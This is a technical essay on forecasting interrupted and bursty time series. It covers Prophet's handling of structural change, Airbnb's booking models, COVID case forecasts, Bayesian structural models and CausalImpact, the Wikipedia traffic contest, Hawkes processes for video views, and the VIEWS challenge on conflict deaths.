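Prophet fits one weekly pattern to the whole history, so after a lasting change in demand it estimates something close to a weighted average of the old and new patterns. Suppose a café used to sell 300 fewer coffees on Saturdays than its weekly average, and only 50 fewer once office workers stayed at home. If a fifth of the history comes after the change, the fitted Saturday effect is about 0.8 × (−300) + 0.2 × (−50) = −250. Each Saturday forecast is then about 200 coffees too low.

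Facebook's solution is to fit a separate weekly pattern for each period, as it does for Peyton Manning's page. For the café, the analyst would mark every date as before or after the lockdown began. Future dates also need this marking, so the analyst has to decide whether the old weekly pattern will return. Marking them all as "after" assumes that it won't.

The new pattern uses only the new data. After 60 days the café has eight or nine Saturdays, so the standard error of the Saturday effect is about 17 coffees, which is small enough for a weekly pattern. But 60 days of data can't determine the 20 coefficients of a separate yearly pattern.

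Separate seasonal patterns don't capture the drop in average sales either. Each pattern averages zero over a full cycle, so switching from one to the other changes the shape of the week but not its average sales. The café's model would also need a step or an event to account for the lost sales.

A structural model can adjust its weekly pattern without being given the date of the change, but only as fast as its seasonal variance allows. If the pattern was stable for years beforehand, that variance will be small and the adjustment slow.

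### Australia's closed border and Melbourne's lockdowns

Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar (2024), in *Forecasting interrupted time series*, tested several of these approaches on real data. Their first series is the monthly number of short-term visitors to Australia, which fell almost to zero when the border closed in March 2020. The low point was 2,250 in April. The border officially reopened in February 2022. They forecast the next twelve months at the end of each year from 2019 to 2022, using exponential smoothing and ARIMA models fitted to logarithms. None of the forecasts made at the end of 2019 anticipated the closure. The later ones differed greatly:

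| Treatment of the closure | Forecast for 2021 | Forecast for 2022 | Forecast for 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing, no event listed | Low, like recent months | Nearly flat, missed the recovery | Close |
| Indicator for the closure, plus a recovery slope from October 2021 | Fairly good | Far too high | Much better |
| Closure months set to missing | As if there had been no pandemic | As if there had been no pandemic | Much better, but the intervals were too narrow |

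The 2022 error in the second row is large because the model estimated the recovery slope from only three months of data. On a log scale, a constant slope means exponential growth, so a small error in the slope soon becomes a large error in the number of visitors. The forecaster knew that the border was reopening but not how quickly people would return.

Their second series is the average daily count from 25 pedestrian sensors in Melbourne, which had six lockdowns lasting between 5 and 111 days. Each week they forecast the next seven days. An ARIMA model with no lockdown information adapted fairly well. It missed the first few weeks of the first lockdown but only the first day or two of each later one. Adding an indicator for lockdown days improved the forecasts a little, except around the first lockdown. Many people had started staying at home more than a week before it officially began,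 and they were slow to return to the city when it ended.

Melbourne is a favourable case for a lockdown indicator because the city locked down repeatedly, so the effect of later lockdowns can be estimated from the early ones. The test may also overstate how much the indicator helps, because it uses the actual lockdown dates, which a forecaster would not always have known a week ahead.

Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar don't rank the approaches by accuracy, because some of them are meant to estimate what would have happened without the pandemic. They recommend an indicator if the interruption is simple, and a fast-adapting model if the interruption's timing is unknown or the period afterwards will probably be very different. Treating data from the interruption as missing is useful when only forecasts for the period afterwards matter, but someone still has to decide when normal conditions have returned.

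### Airbnb's bookings

Only part of demand at Airbnb recovered. The home-rental company needs to forecast when guests will travel, which determines when it can record the revenue, but it first sees when they book. In *What COVID did to our forecasting models* (2026), Harrison Katz, who leads the company's financial data science, writes that its models had learned a stable relation between booking dates and travel dates, and that the pandemic broke it. When a region reopened, people booked trips for the following week. When a new variant arrived, last-minute bookings dried up, but people kept booking trips far in the future.

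Airbnb split the forecast into two models. One predicts how many nights guests book each day, and the other predicts what share of those nights falls in each future period. Multiplying the two predictions gives the forecast by travel date.

A hypothetical example shows why it helps to split bookings by lead time. Suppose guests book 1,000 nights a week, with 30% for the next month, 40% for one to three months ahead and 30% for later. After the shock, bookings recover to 1,000 a week, but the shares are now 45%, 35% and 20%. The total doesn't show this change. A forecast that uses the old shares would put 300 nights more than three months ahead, when the actual number is 200.

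Airbnb's demand also changed in ways that outlasted the drop in bookings. Total bookings had largely recovered by late 2021, but guests were still booking closer to their trips than before. Katz and colleagues measured the change by adding up the absolute differences between each period's current share of nights and its share in January 2019, then halving the total. In the example, the differences of 15, 5 and 10 points mean that 15% of the nights have moved to a different period. In data on four large American cities, this measure jumped in 2020 and had fallen only partway back by the end of 2022. The change was larger and more persistent for international guests. Stays of 28 nights or more also nearly doubled their share of the total, which is still well above its 2019 level.

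The company first tried adding indicator variables for the COVID period. These fitted past data well but forecast badly, because the pandemic was a series of different shocks, each of which needed a new coefficient. Pedestrian counts in Melbourne had been easier to model because the lockdowns there were similar to each other.

Airbnb then built a model in which the shares can move gradually from an old pattern to a new one. It estimates which shares gain and which lose, the total size of the shift, and how much of it has happened. Progress rises from 0% to 100% along the same S-shaped curve as Prophet's logistic trend. With a growth rate of 1 a month, the shift is 12% complete two months before the midpoint and 88% complete two months after it. At a much higher rate, the shift is almost immediate. A forecast can use the curve to continue a half-finished shift, which an indicator does not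 allow.

Katz reports a test of one-period-ahead forecasts for the months from July 2020 to March 2021. The original model had no term for the shift, and its 80% intervals contained only 54% of the outcomes. Coverage was 71% with indicators and 80% with the gradual shift. The model with the gradual shift also reduced the average error in the shares, by 31% according to the article's text and by 24% according to the caption of its results table.

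The impressive coverage figures come from one company's test of its own model on one crisis. The test starts in July because the model needs several months of data after a shock to estimate the new pattern, so it would have been little help in March 2020, when the company needed it most. Early in a shift, a small change that is nearly complete looks the same in the data as a large one that has just begun.

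### Forecasting the infections

The number of infections is even harder for Prophet to forecast, because it switches between rising and falling every few weeks. In *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19*, Banholzer, Mellan and colleagues (2023) compared five models on daily reported cases in Arizona, California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and New York. Every Sunday from March 2020 to March 2021, they fitted each model to the previous 56 days and forecast the next two weeks.

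Two of the models, EpiEstim and EpiNow2, are mechanistic, which means they describe how the disease spreads. They calculate new infections from recent ones and the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. The other three are statistical: Prophet, an ARIMA model with a weekly pattern, and a Gaussian process, which assumes that values are more strongly correlated the closer together the days are.

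The researchers gave Prophet favourable conditions by modelling the logarithm of cases, using full sampling and trying several values of the trend setting τ. The best value was 0.45, nine times the default.

They scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the distance between a forecast distribution and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and for a single-number forecast the CRPS equals the absolute error. A narrow distribution scores better than a wide one with the same centre if the outcome is close to that centre, but worse if it is far away. For example, if the forecast follows a normal distribution and the outcome is 0.4 from its centre, a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a CRPS of 0.34, and a standard deviation of 0.3 gives 0.26. If the outcome is at the centre, the scores are 0.02 and 0.07.

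Prophet had the worst average score at one and two weeks, and the Gaussian process had the best, though the differences at one week were small. Prophet's 50% and 95% intervals contained the outcome less often than they should have. The same was true of the ARIMA model and EpiEstim, while the Gaussian process and EpiNow2 had good coverage.

Yet Prophet was the best of the five at predicting sharp rises, defined as increases of more than 25% in a week. The test measured how well each model's predicted probabilities separated weeks with such a rise from weeks without one. It excluded periods with few cases, and a quarter of the remaining observations were sharp rises.

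Both results probably have the same cause. With the default placement of changepoints, Prophet's slope is constant over the last 11 or so days of a 56-day history, and the forecast extends it. On a log scale, a constant slope means exponential growth. If cases have been rising by 5% a day, the forecast for a week later is about 40% higher. Extending the slope is useful while a wave is building but badly wrong at its peak. In Arizona, two-week forecasts from most of the models overshot the January 2021 peak and missed the decline that followed.

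The comparison used case counts as they stood in January 2022, after corrections, so forecasters working at the time would have had worse data. It also gave the models no information about restrictions. Banholzer and colleagues discuss a related study in which combined forecasts from people were more accurate than those of mechanistic models, which often overshot the peaks. They suggest that the human forecasters could allow for restrictions as governments introduced them, before any effect appeared in the case counts.

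## Search data and measured event effects: Bayesian structural models

Official statistics often lag behind events. When Americans lose their jobs, many search Google for an unemployment office within days, but the government's count of new unemployment claims for a week ending on Saturday comes out the following Thursday. In *Predicting the Present with Bayesian Structural Time Series*, a talk on their work at Google, Scott and Varian (2013) described using search data to estimate the count before its release. Economists call an estimate of the current period a nowcast.

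The model is a Bayesian version of the structural model used for the seat-belt law, with a prior on each unknown parameter. The software estimates the model by full sampling, which is optional in Prophet.

### Choosing among a hundred search terms

The equation is

y(t) = μ(t) + γ(t) + β₁x₁(t) + … + β₁₀₀x₁₀₀(t) + ε(t)

The trend μ(t) has a level and a slope that both change at random, and γ(t) is a yearly pattern with 52 weekly effects. Each x is the popularity of one search term in the same week. Google's search data began in 2004, so Scott and Varian had less than ten years of weekly data, and a model with 100 unrestricted coefficients would have fitted a lot of noise.

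They therefore gave the coefficients a spike-and-slab prior. The spike is the probability that a coefficient is exactly zero, and the slab is a wide normal distribution for its value otherwise. The analyst sets the spike by estimating how many terms will matter. If the analyst expects three out of 100 to matter, each term starts with a 3% chance of inclusion.

Bayes' rule then updates that chance by multiplying the odds by the strength of the evidence. The starting odds are 0.03/0.97 = 0.031. If the claims data are 500 times as probable with a term in the model as without it, the odds rise to 15.5, a probability of 94%. If they are only five times as probable, the probability is 13%.

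Prophet's Laplace prior on slope changes also produces exact zeros, but only in the single best estimate. In posterior draws, every slope change would differ at least slightly from zero. Under a spike-and-slab prior, the draws contain exact zeros, so the share of draws that include a term estimates the probability that it belongs in the model.

Each round of the calculation has three steps.

1. Using the current coefficients and variances, draw a possible path for the trend and the yearly pattern with the Kalman filter.
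2. Subtract that path from the claims. Go through the search terms one at a time and include or drop each at random, with a probability that depends on how much it improves the fit.
3. Draw new values for the variances and for the coefficients of the included terms, and start again.

The nowcast averages over all the rounds, so it does not depend on any single choice of terms. In *Bayesian Variable Selection for Nowcasting Economic Time Series*, Scott and Varian (2015) use this averaging to guard against overfitting.

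"Unemployment office" appeared in every draw, "filing for unemployment" in 94% and "Idaho unemployment" in 47%. The next two terms, "sirius internet radio" (14%) and "sirius internet" (11%), have no obvious connection with layoffs. In a similar model of retail sales, Google's category for scientific equipment was at first the most important predictor. The prior limits how many terms enter the model, but it can't rule out coincidences. Scott and Varian accept that an analyst should exclude some candidates by hand.

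### Errors in the 2008–09 recession

Scott and Varian compared the model's one-week-ahead errors with and without search data. The search terms helped little in normal times but let the model adapt quickly in the recession. *Fitting Bayesian structural time series with the bsts R package* (Scott, 2017) repeats the comparison with ten search terms. Around the spike in claims near 2009, errors accumulated faster without the terms but at about the same rate as before with them.

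A model without search data can respond to a surge in claims only after the official count arrives, and even then it adjusts its estimate by only a fraction of the forecast error. Adding a regression on searches lets the model adjust its estimate in the same week as the surge.

This comparison overstates how well the model would have performed at the time. The software calculated each week's error from earlier claims, but it used parameters estimated from the whole series, including the recession. The 100 candidate terms came from Google Correlate, a tool that found the searches most closely correlated with a given series. If that series included the recession, the tool favoured terms that had risen during the recession.

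Yi, Ning and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting unemployment using Internet search data via PRISM*, ran a stricter test by refitting each model every week using only the claims and searches available by then. Their own method, PRISM, removes the seasonal pattern, then runs a regression on past claims and current searches. The table gives each model's root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) divided by that of the naive forecast, so a value below 1 means the model had a smaller error than the naive forecast.

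| Period | Bayesian structural model with searches | TBATS, no searches | PRISM with searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2016 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| 2017–2019 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 21 March–4 April 2020 | 0.54 | 1.86 | 0.68 |
| 11–25 April 2020 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 4–18 July 2020 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 0.63 |

The structural model did best when claims surged in March 2020, which fits Scott and Varian's account, but its typical error was still about 1.3 million claims. In the calm years before the pandemic it barely beat the naive forecast, and TBATS did much better without any search data. Yi and colleagues report that the errors of every method except their own accumulated considerably faster during the 2008 crisis. Scott's chart doesn't show this for the models with search data, probably because their parameters already reflected the recession.

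The test has its own biases. Yi and colleagues designed PRISM and ran its rivals with default settings. They also picked their 25 search terms in January 2018, so the results through 2017, unlike those for 2020, contain some hindsight.

Other researchers have since applied the approach to statistics that are published less often. For example, *Nowcasting Growth using Google Trends Data* uses it for quarterly US economic growth.

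### Projecting what would have happened

Scott also helped develop a second use of these models: measuring the effect of an event that has already happened. Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015) present the method in *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models*, and Google released it as a software package called CausalImpact.

To measure what an advertising campaign did to sales, we need to know what sales would have been without it. CausalImpact estimates this from control series, which are regressors that the event did not affect, such as sales in a country with no campaign. If the event comes just after period n, the method first fits

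y(t) = μ(t) + Σ βⱼxⱼ(t) + ε(t), for t = 1 to n

with a spike-and-slab prior to choose among the controls. It then projects the series past the event, using the values that the controls actually took. For each draw of the parameters, this gives a projected value ỹ(t), and the effect is

effect(t) = y(t) − ỹ(t), for t > n

Adding up the daily effects gives the total, and the spread of the draws gives its interval.

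The seat-belt model used an event indicator, which assumed that the effect arrived at once and never faded. CausalImpact assumes no shape for the effect, so the estimated effect can grow and then fade. But the estimate becomes less certain with time, because the level may have drifted since the event for other reasons.

The package guide, *An R package for causal inference using Bayesian structural time-series models* by Brodersen and Hauser, gives an example with artificial data. The outcome is 1.2 times a control series plus noise, and an event adds 10 to each of the last 30 periods. Over those periods the outcome totals 3,511. The model projects 3,196 without the event, with a 95% interval from 3,176 to 3,217. The estimated effect is

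3,511 − 3,196 = 315, or 315/3,196 = 9.9%

Subtracting the ends of the projection's interval from 3,511 gives an interval of 294 to 335 for the effect. This interval contains the true effect, which is 30 × 10 = 300.

### Simulations and an advertising campaign

Brodersen and colleagues ran 256 simulations for each of several effect sizes. Each simulated series lasted 18 months, with the event starting after month 12, and combined two control series with a drifting level. The method missed a 1% effect about nine times in ten and detected a 25% effect in most cases. For a 10% effect, the 95% intervals contained the true effect roughly 95% of the time, regardless of the campaign's length. The test was favourable because the data were generated by the same type of model that was fitted to them.

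Starting 90 days after the event, they then tripled the size of the random changes in the regression coefficients. The estimates became considerably less reliable, even though the model allowed the coefficients to change.

The researchers also tested the method on a real advertising campaign whose effect was known. An American company had run ads on Google for six weeks in 95 randomly chosen market areas out of 190. The outcome was the number of visits from Google's results page, including clicks on the company's ordinary links, because the ads drew some clicks away from those links. The researchers combined the data from the 95 areas and treated them as a single region.

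| Analysis | Estimated increase in visits | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional analysis of the experiment | 84,700 | 19% to 22% |
| CausalImpact, areas without ads as controls | 88,400 (22%) | 13% to 30% |
| CausalImpact, searches about the industry as controls | 85,900 (21%) | 12% to 30% |
| CausalImpact applied to the areas without ads | 2% | −6% to 10% |

The third row matters most in practice, since few companies have a randomly chosen set of areas without ads. Its estimate is within 2% of the experimental one, and the last row shows no significant effect where there were no ads. But the industry searches did not account for a spike in visits shortly before the campaign, which occurred in both groups of areas and seems to have been specific to this company. If that spike had come during the campaign, the analysis would have counted it as an effect of the ads. The results also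 come from a single campaign analysed by Google's own staff, so they provide little evidence of how the method performs elsewhere.

### Controls must not react to the event

A regressor for measuring an event's effect should be unaffected by the event, whereas nowcasting needs one that responds to it. A search term that reacts to layoffs is useful for nowcasting unemployment claims but would be a poor control for measuring how a lockdown affected them. The lockdown would cause a surge in searches, which would raise the model's projection of claims without the lockdown. The estimated effect could then be close to zero even if claims had risen by millions.

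Even a smaller effect of the event on the control biases the estimate. If the event in the guide's example had also raised the control by 5%, the projection would rise to about 3,196 × 1.05 = 3,356, and the estimated effect would fall from 315 to 155. If the event had lowered the control, the method would have overestimated the effect.

Apart from the event's own effect, the relation between the controls and the outcome must also stay the same after the event. A shock can break such a relation, as happened at Airbnb between when guests booked and when they traveled. Brodersen and Hauser describe an option that lets the coefficients change over time, but advise against combining it with a changing level because the model then often becomes too flexible.

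Analysts can partly check these conditions. They can run the analysis with an imaginary event at an earlier date, when it should find no effect. *Interrupted Time Series Analysis Of Count Data With Nuisance Interruptions* (2026) adds a test that treats each control as the outcome and looks for an effect of the event on it. If people may have reacted before the event, the paper suggests moving the start date earlier, for instance to the day a law was first proposed. An analysis of Melbourne's first lockdown that used the official start date would have counted the earlier fall in pedestrians as normal behaviour.

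Testing an imaginary event in an earlier year can't reveal whether something else happened at the same time as the real one. *Let Time Tell* (2026) therefore argues each case from outside knowledge. For the court ruling on Washington DC's handgun ban, it reasons that people did not buy guns early, since the outcome was uncertain and the ban prevented legal purchases.

A good control should also respond to those other events, so that the method does not attribute their effects to the event under study. Rear passengers were such a control in the seat-belt study. Using several controls is not always safer. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) points out that controls exposed to the same concurrent event share the same error, so their agreement may be misleading.

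### False alarms

CausalImpact's intervals can be too narrow even with suitable controls. In its *Geo-experiment Simulation Study*, Recast, which sells marketing measurement, tested four tools on artificial daily sales with one treated market and up to 20 controls. The campaign raised sales by 7.5% for two weeks in half of the datasets and had no effect in the rest.

CausalImpact reported an effect in 28–30% of the datasets that had none, when the rate should have been 5%. Its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 70–72% of the time, and its estimates were 2 to 4 percentage points too high on average. Meta's GeoLift gave false alarms in only 3–5% of cases but missed 89–96% of real effects.

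The real effects were almost impossible to detect reliably. The simulated sales had daily noise of about 20%, part of which carried over to the next day. By a rough calculation, a two-week average still varied by about 7%, so a correct 95% interval would be at least ±14% and would usually include zero. CausalImpact found 52–66% of the real effects largely because its intervals were too narrow. Recast also left out national events that move all markets together, which are the main reason to use controls.

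The prior on how far the level moves each day strongly affects the intervals. The default is 0.01 standard deviations of the data, and Brodersen and Hauser call 0.1 a safer choice when in doubt. Suppose the noise is 0.2 standard deviations and the level really moves by the amount in the prior. The standard error of the average effect over 30 days is then about 0.07 standard deviations with the default and 0.35 with the safer setting, so an effect would have to be five times as large to count as significant with the safer setting. If the true level drifts more than the default allows, the method will report ordinary drift as an effect.

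Pellegrini (2026), in *Sensitivity and Early Detection of Bayesian Causal Impact Models for Marketing Interventions*, tested CausalImpact as an early-warning system at Despegar, a travel company. The data were six months of daily counts of automated messages to customers who had abandoned a purchase. Pellegrini fitted the model to the first five months and artificially reduced the counts in the sixth. An alarm went off if more than 40% of the days so far were below the projection's interval. These are the results for 80% intervals, from 100 runs each:

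| Days since the change | Low days needed for an alarm | Alarms with no reduction | Alarms with a 30% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 5% | 78% |
| 7 | 3 | 78% | 100% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 5% |
| 15 | 7 | 0% | 0% |

Pellegrini blames the rule, which requires more low days as time passes. But a constant 30% reduction should keep roughly the same share of days below the interval. More likely, the real counts were below the projection in the first week and above it afterwards. All the runs used the same month with some noise added, so they would all repeat this error.

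The proposed replacement, an alarm after three days in a row below the central projection, would also produce many false alarms. If the projection is right and each day has an independent 50% chance of falling below it, a three-day run occurs within 15 days about 68% of the time.

### Why this does not forecast next month

A forecast of next month's claims requires next month's search data, just as the seat-belt model requires future petrol prices, and Scott's software produces no forecast until the user supplies those values. A forecaster could predict the searches first, but a prediction made in February 2020 from past searches would have missed the surge in March. Any error in the search forecast also carries over to the claims forecast. If each extra point on the search index is associated with 10,000 more claims, a search forecast that is 30 points too low makes the claims forecast 300,000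 too low. The model's intervals would not account for this error because the model treats the supplied search values as known.

PRISM avoids the problem by fitting a separate equation for each forecast horizon to relate future claims to today's searches. We can measure the searches' contribution by comparing the forecast errors Yi and colleagues report with and without them.

| Horizon | Reduction in error from searches, 2007–2016 | Reduction in error from searches, 2017–2019 |
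|---|---|---|
| Current week | 24% | 10% |
| 1 week ahead | 9% | 3% |
| 2 weeks ahead | 9% | 3% |
| 3 weeks ahead | 10% | 2% |

Most of the benefit of search data disappears after the current week, because searches reflect current job losses but contain much less information about future ones.

Without regressors, a longer forecast depends on the trend, and a slope that changes at random makes the intervals extremely wide. In Scott's example, a 360-day forecast of the S&P 500 share index included a small chance that it would fall nearly to zero. The software offers an alternative in which the slope returns to a long-run value D:

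slope(t+1) = D + ρ × (slope(t) − D) + disturbance

With D = 1 and ρ = 0.9, a slope that is currently 6 is expected to fall to 2.7 after ten periods. The two trends gave similar central forecasts for the share index, but the second gave far more plausible intervals. The second trend helps with ordinary fluctuations in growth but does not help predict a recession.

CausalImpact's projections use the controls' values from after the event, so they are not forecasts either. A projection may closely match sales in a region with no campaign because it uses those later values. *Coupled Supply and Demand Forecasting in Platform Accommodation Markets* (2026) notes that such methods evaluate past interventions, while a forecaster needs the effects of future ones.

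A measured effect can still help forecast a scheduled event. If the advertiser planned a similar campaign for next spring, it could add 22% to the forecast for those six weeks. The interval of 13% to 30% would be too narrow, because it describes uncertainty about the effect of one past campaign and leaves out how much effects vary between campaigns.

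## Web traffic and conflict deaths: series made mostly of irregular bursts

In 2017 the data-science website Kaggle offered $25,000 in prizes for forecasts of the daily views of Wikipedia pages. *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* (2021) describes the data as 145,063 daily series from 1 July 2015 to 10 September 2017. One page can have several series because the contest counted different types of traffic separately. Few pages have a yearly cycle like the one the football season gives Peyton Manning's page, and about a quarter of the series include days with no recorded views.

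Teams had to forecast each day's views from 13 September to 13 November 2017, according to *TSPP* (2023). The organisers collected the actual views as they came in, so nobody could fit a model to them. *WTF* (Almeida, 2017), a participant's blog post, gives the number of entrants as 1,095.

The contest measured accuracy by the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (SMAPE), which is the average over all days and pages of

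200% × |forecast − actual| / (forecast + actual)

The rules, which *DSGym* (2026) reproduces, set the error to zero when the forecast and the actual count are both zero. The error for a single day cannot exceed 200%. Forecasting one view on a day with none gives an error of 200%, while forecasting 100 views on a day with 3,000 gives 187%.

This cap gives teams little reason to forecast bursts. Suppose a page gets 100 views a day on 29 days and 3,000 on one day. Forecasting the mean, 197, for every day gives a SMAPE of 69%, because it is far too high on the 29 ordinary days. Forecasting the median, 100, gives a SMAPE of 6%, although it misses the burst.

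### What won, and how simple methods fared

*Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2020) reviews the leading entries. Neural networks took six of the top eight places. The winner averaged several recurrent neural networks, which read a series one day at a time and carry information forward from earlier days, and trained each network on all the pages together. Because such networks tend to lose information from far back in a series, the winner also supplied the page views from a quarter, half a year and a year earlier, which let the model pick up yearly patterns.

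The eighth-place entry was much simpler. It used Kalman filters, the calculation behind structural models, for pages with a clear pattern. For noisy pages, it took the median of recent views over several windows of different lengths, then used the median of those medians as the forecast, so a short burst had little effect. If the medians over three windows were 100, 110 and 130, the forecast would be 110.

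This entry's error was about 6% higher than the winner's. Bojer and Meldgaard put the winner's error at 27% below the naive forecast's, so the simple entry's error must have been about 23% below it. Most of the winner's improvement over the naive forecast was therefore possible without a neural network, although the review doesn't separate how much the medians and the filters each contributed. The naive forecast also did better than the seasonal naive one, which suggests that seasonality was of little help in forecasting many pages.

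None of the solutions that Bojer and Meldgaard describe used Prophet. Only 12 of the top 25 teams explained their methods, so some of the others may have used it. Researchers still test models on the data. Nixtla's *Forecasting 145,000 Time Series in 7 Minutes with TimeGPT*, for instance, reports that the company's own pretrained model had a SMAPE 18.8% below that of a strong statistical baseline.

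All these results mainly concern ordinary days. For evidence on the bursts themselves, a study of YouTube is more useful.

### Sudden shocks and gradual build-ups

Crane and Sornette (2008), in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function*, collected view counts for nearly five million videos over eight months. The paper opens with two examples from web searches. Searches for "tsunami" jumped at once after an outside shock, the Indian Ocean disaster of December 2004, and then slowly declined. Searches for a Harry Potter film grew for weeks before its release as people talked to each other, then fell at about the same pace.

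About 90% of the videos had little activity or varied like a random count. The other 10%, roughly 500,000 videos, had bursts. Crane and Sornette sorted these by the share of each video's views that fell on its busiest day, and measured how quickly views declined after the peak. The decline followed a power law, with views t days after the peak proportional to 1/tᵖ, so a larger p means a faster decline.

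| Type of burst | Share of views on the busiest day | Most common exponent p |
|---|---|---|
| Outside shock, little sharing | 80–100% | 1.4 |
| Outside shock, much sharing | 20–80% | 0.6 |
| Build-up through sharing | 0–20% | 0.2 |

They suggest calling the videos "junk", "quality" and "viral". A junk video gets a burst of attention, perhaps from spam, but few viewers pass it on.

The sorting partly determines the order of the exponents, since a video with over 80% of its views on one day has to decline quickly. Two other results are more convincing. The theory predicts exponents of 1 + θ, 1 − θ and 1 − 2θ, where θ describes how long people wait before acting on something they have seen, and a single value, θ = 0.4, gives all three. Crane and Sornette also regrouped the videos by their decline alone and found that those with an exponent near 0.2 had much more growth before the peak, as the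 theory predicts.

Constant media coverage may produce a still faster decline. *New Power Law Signature of Media Exposure in Human Response Waiting Time* (2009) predicts an exponent of 2.5 for a task that the media keep publicizing, and uses donations after the 2004 tsunami as an example.

### Views that cause more views

The theory behind these exponents is a self-exciting process, also called a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. For video views, the expected rate at time t is

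λ(t) = V(t) + Σ μᵢ φ(t − tᵢ)

where the sum runs over all earlier views. V(t) is the rate of views that arrive independently, for example through a link on a news site. The viewer at time tᵢ goes on to cause μᵢ further views on average, and φ spreads these over the following hours, days and weeks. In Crane and Sornette's version, φ falls as 1/t^(1+θ), so most people act soon but a few act much later.

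Suppose each view triggers 0.8 further views on average. One initial view leads to 0.8 views directly, those lead to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and so on. The expected total is

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5

At an average of 0.9 the total is 10, and at 0.95 it is 20. The total grows without limit as the average approaches 1, so a small error in estimating how readily people share something becomes a large error in the forecast size of the burst.

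Chance adds to the difficulty. If the number of views that each view triggers follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of independent events, an initial view has a 45% chance of triggering no others. A few initial views set off long chains, so the total per initial view still averages 5, with a standard deviation of 10.

Sharing also explains the slow declines. If the average is well below 1, most chains end quickly and views fall at the rate at which people respond to the original shock. If it is near 1, many later views come through long chains of sharing, and the delay at each link slows the decline.

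### The missing feedback

Two web pages might each get about 100 views a day. On the first, all 100 readers arrive independently. On the second, only 20 do, but each view triggers an average of 0.8 more, so the daily average is 20/(1 − 0.8) = 100. A model with only a trend and a weekly pattern would give both pages the same forecast. If a news site then sends 1,000 extra readers to each, the first page gains 1,000 views and the second gains 5,000.

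Prophet has no term for this feedback, so high traffic today barely changes its forecast for tomorrow.

A structural model responds to today's traffic, but its forecast doesn't follow the way the excess fades. In the simple case where every triggered view on the second page arrives exactly one day later, the expected excess after the shock is 800 views on the first day, 640 on the second, 328 on the fifth and 12 on the twentieth. A local level model with a gain of 0.27 adds 270 views to its forecast for every future day, so the forecast is too low for the first five days and too high after that.

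An ARIMA model with one lag would forecast this simplified page well, and an analyst could add a similar term to a structural model. Real bursts are harder to forecast because their rate of decline changes. With an exponent of 0.6, views fall by 34% between the first and second day after the peak, but by less than 6% between the tenth and eleventh. Chen and Liu's δ would have to rise from 0.66 to 0.94 within ten days, but their formula keeps it constant.

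### What can be forecast once a burst has begun

The date of an outside shock remains unpredictable, but the decline afterwards is fairly regular. Suppose a video has 1,000 extra views on the first day after its peak. The exponents then imply:

| Exponent | Extra views on day 2 | Day 10 | Day 30 | Day 100 | Total for days 2–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 379 | 40 | 9 | 2 | 1,500 |
| 0.6 | 660 | 251 | 130 | 63 | 6,900 |
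| 0.2 | 871 | 631 | 506 | 398 | 17,500 |

On the first day, the forecast for the rest of the month ranges from 1,500 to 17,500 views. The second day's count helps narrow this range, although ordinary noise and day-of-week effects make it less reliable. The days before the peak also help, since a gradual build-up suggests the lowest exponent.

The calculation assumes that the peak has passed. During a build-up, a forecaster doesn't know whether the count has peaked, and a second outside shock would restart the process. The three exponents are the most common values in each group, so any one video can decline faster or more slowly. They also come from YouTube in the 2000s, so forecasters should re-estimate them for another site from its past bursts.

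### Counting deaths in armed conflict

Armed conflict also produces long quiet periods and sudden surges. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules of a forecasting challenge that the Peace Research Institute Oslo launched in 2023 through its early-warning project, VIEWS. Thirteen teams submitted 24 models to forecast monthly deaths in conflicts involving at least one state, as recorded by the Uppsala Conflict Data Program.

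Teams could forecast for whole countries, for squares about 55 km wide in Africa and the Middle East, or both. In the main test, they used data up to April 2024 to forecast July 2024 to June 2025. They also forecast each year from 2018 to 2023, using data up to October of the year before.

No deaths occur in 87% of country-months, or in 99% of months for the small squares. In the remaining months, the number of deaths ranges from a handful to many thousands. A single expected number is therefore of little use, so the organisers asked for up to 1,000 draws from each forecast distribution. If 30 of 1,000 draws exceed 500 deaths, the forecast probability of more than 500 deaths is 3%.

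The main score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which Banholzer and colleagues also used for COVID-19 cases. Its formula is

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx

where F(x) is the forecast probability of at most x deaths, and 1(x ≥ y) jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual number y. The score adds up the squared gap between the two over all values of x. Lower is better.

Hegre and colleagues compare two forecasts. The first gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101 deaths. The second gives equal chances of no deaths and 120 deaths. If nobody dies, the first forecast is wrong by 0.1 over a range of 101 deaths, so it scores 0.1² × 101 = 1.01, while the second scores 0.5² × 120 = 30. If 101 people die, the first scores 0.9² × 101 = 81.8 and the second again scores 30.

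The first forecast is better on average when the surge occurs in fewer than about 36% of months. In a country where it occurs in 13%, the first averages 11.5 and the second 30. Forecasting war everywhere therefore produces large errors in the quiet months.

A secondary score divides deaths into 11 ranges, from zero to over 1,000, and is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to the correct range. A forecast that gave this range zero probability would get an infinite penalty, so the organisers add one artificial draw to every range, which limits the penalty to about 10.

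### How hard it is to beat recent history

The organisers supplied simple benchmarks. The most successful one for countries, which they call "conflictology", treats a country's last 12 monthly counts as 12 equally likely outcomes for every future month. These are the average CRPS values for countries:

| Benchmark | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 23.0 | 121.0 | 53.5 | 56.8 |
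| Last available month repeated | 9.5 | 131.0 | 679.0 | 158.2 |
| Country's last 12 months | 9.2 | 124.0 | 50.4 | 49.4 |
| Random months from any country in the past 20 years | 22.5 | 120.3 | 52.7 | 56.2 |

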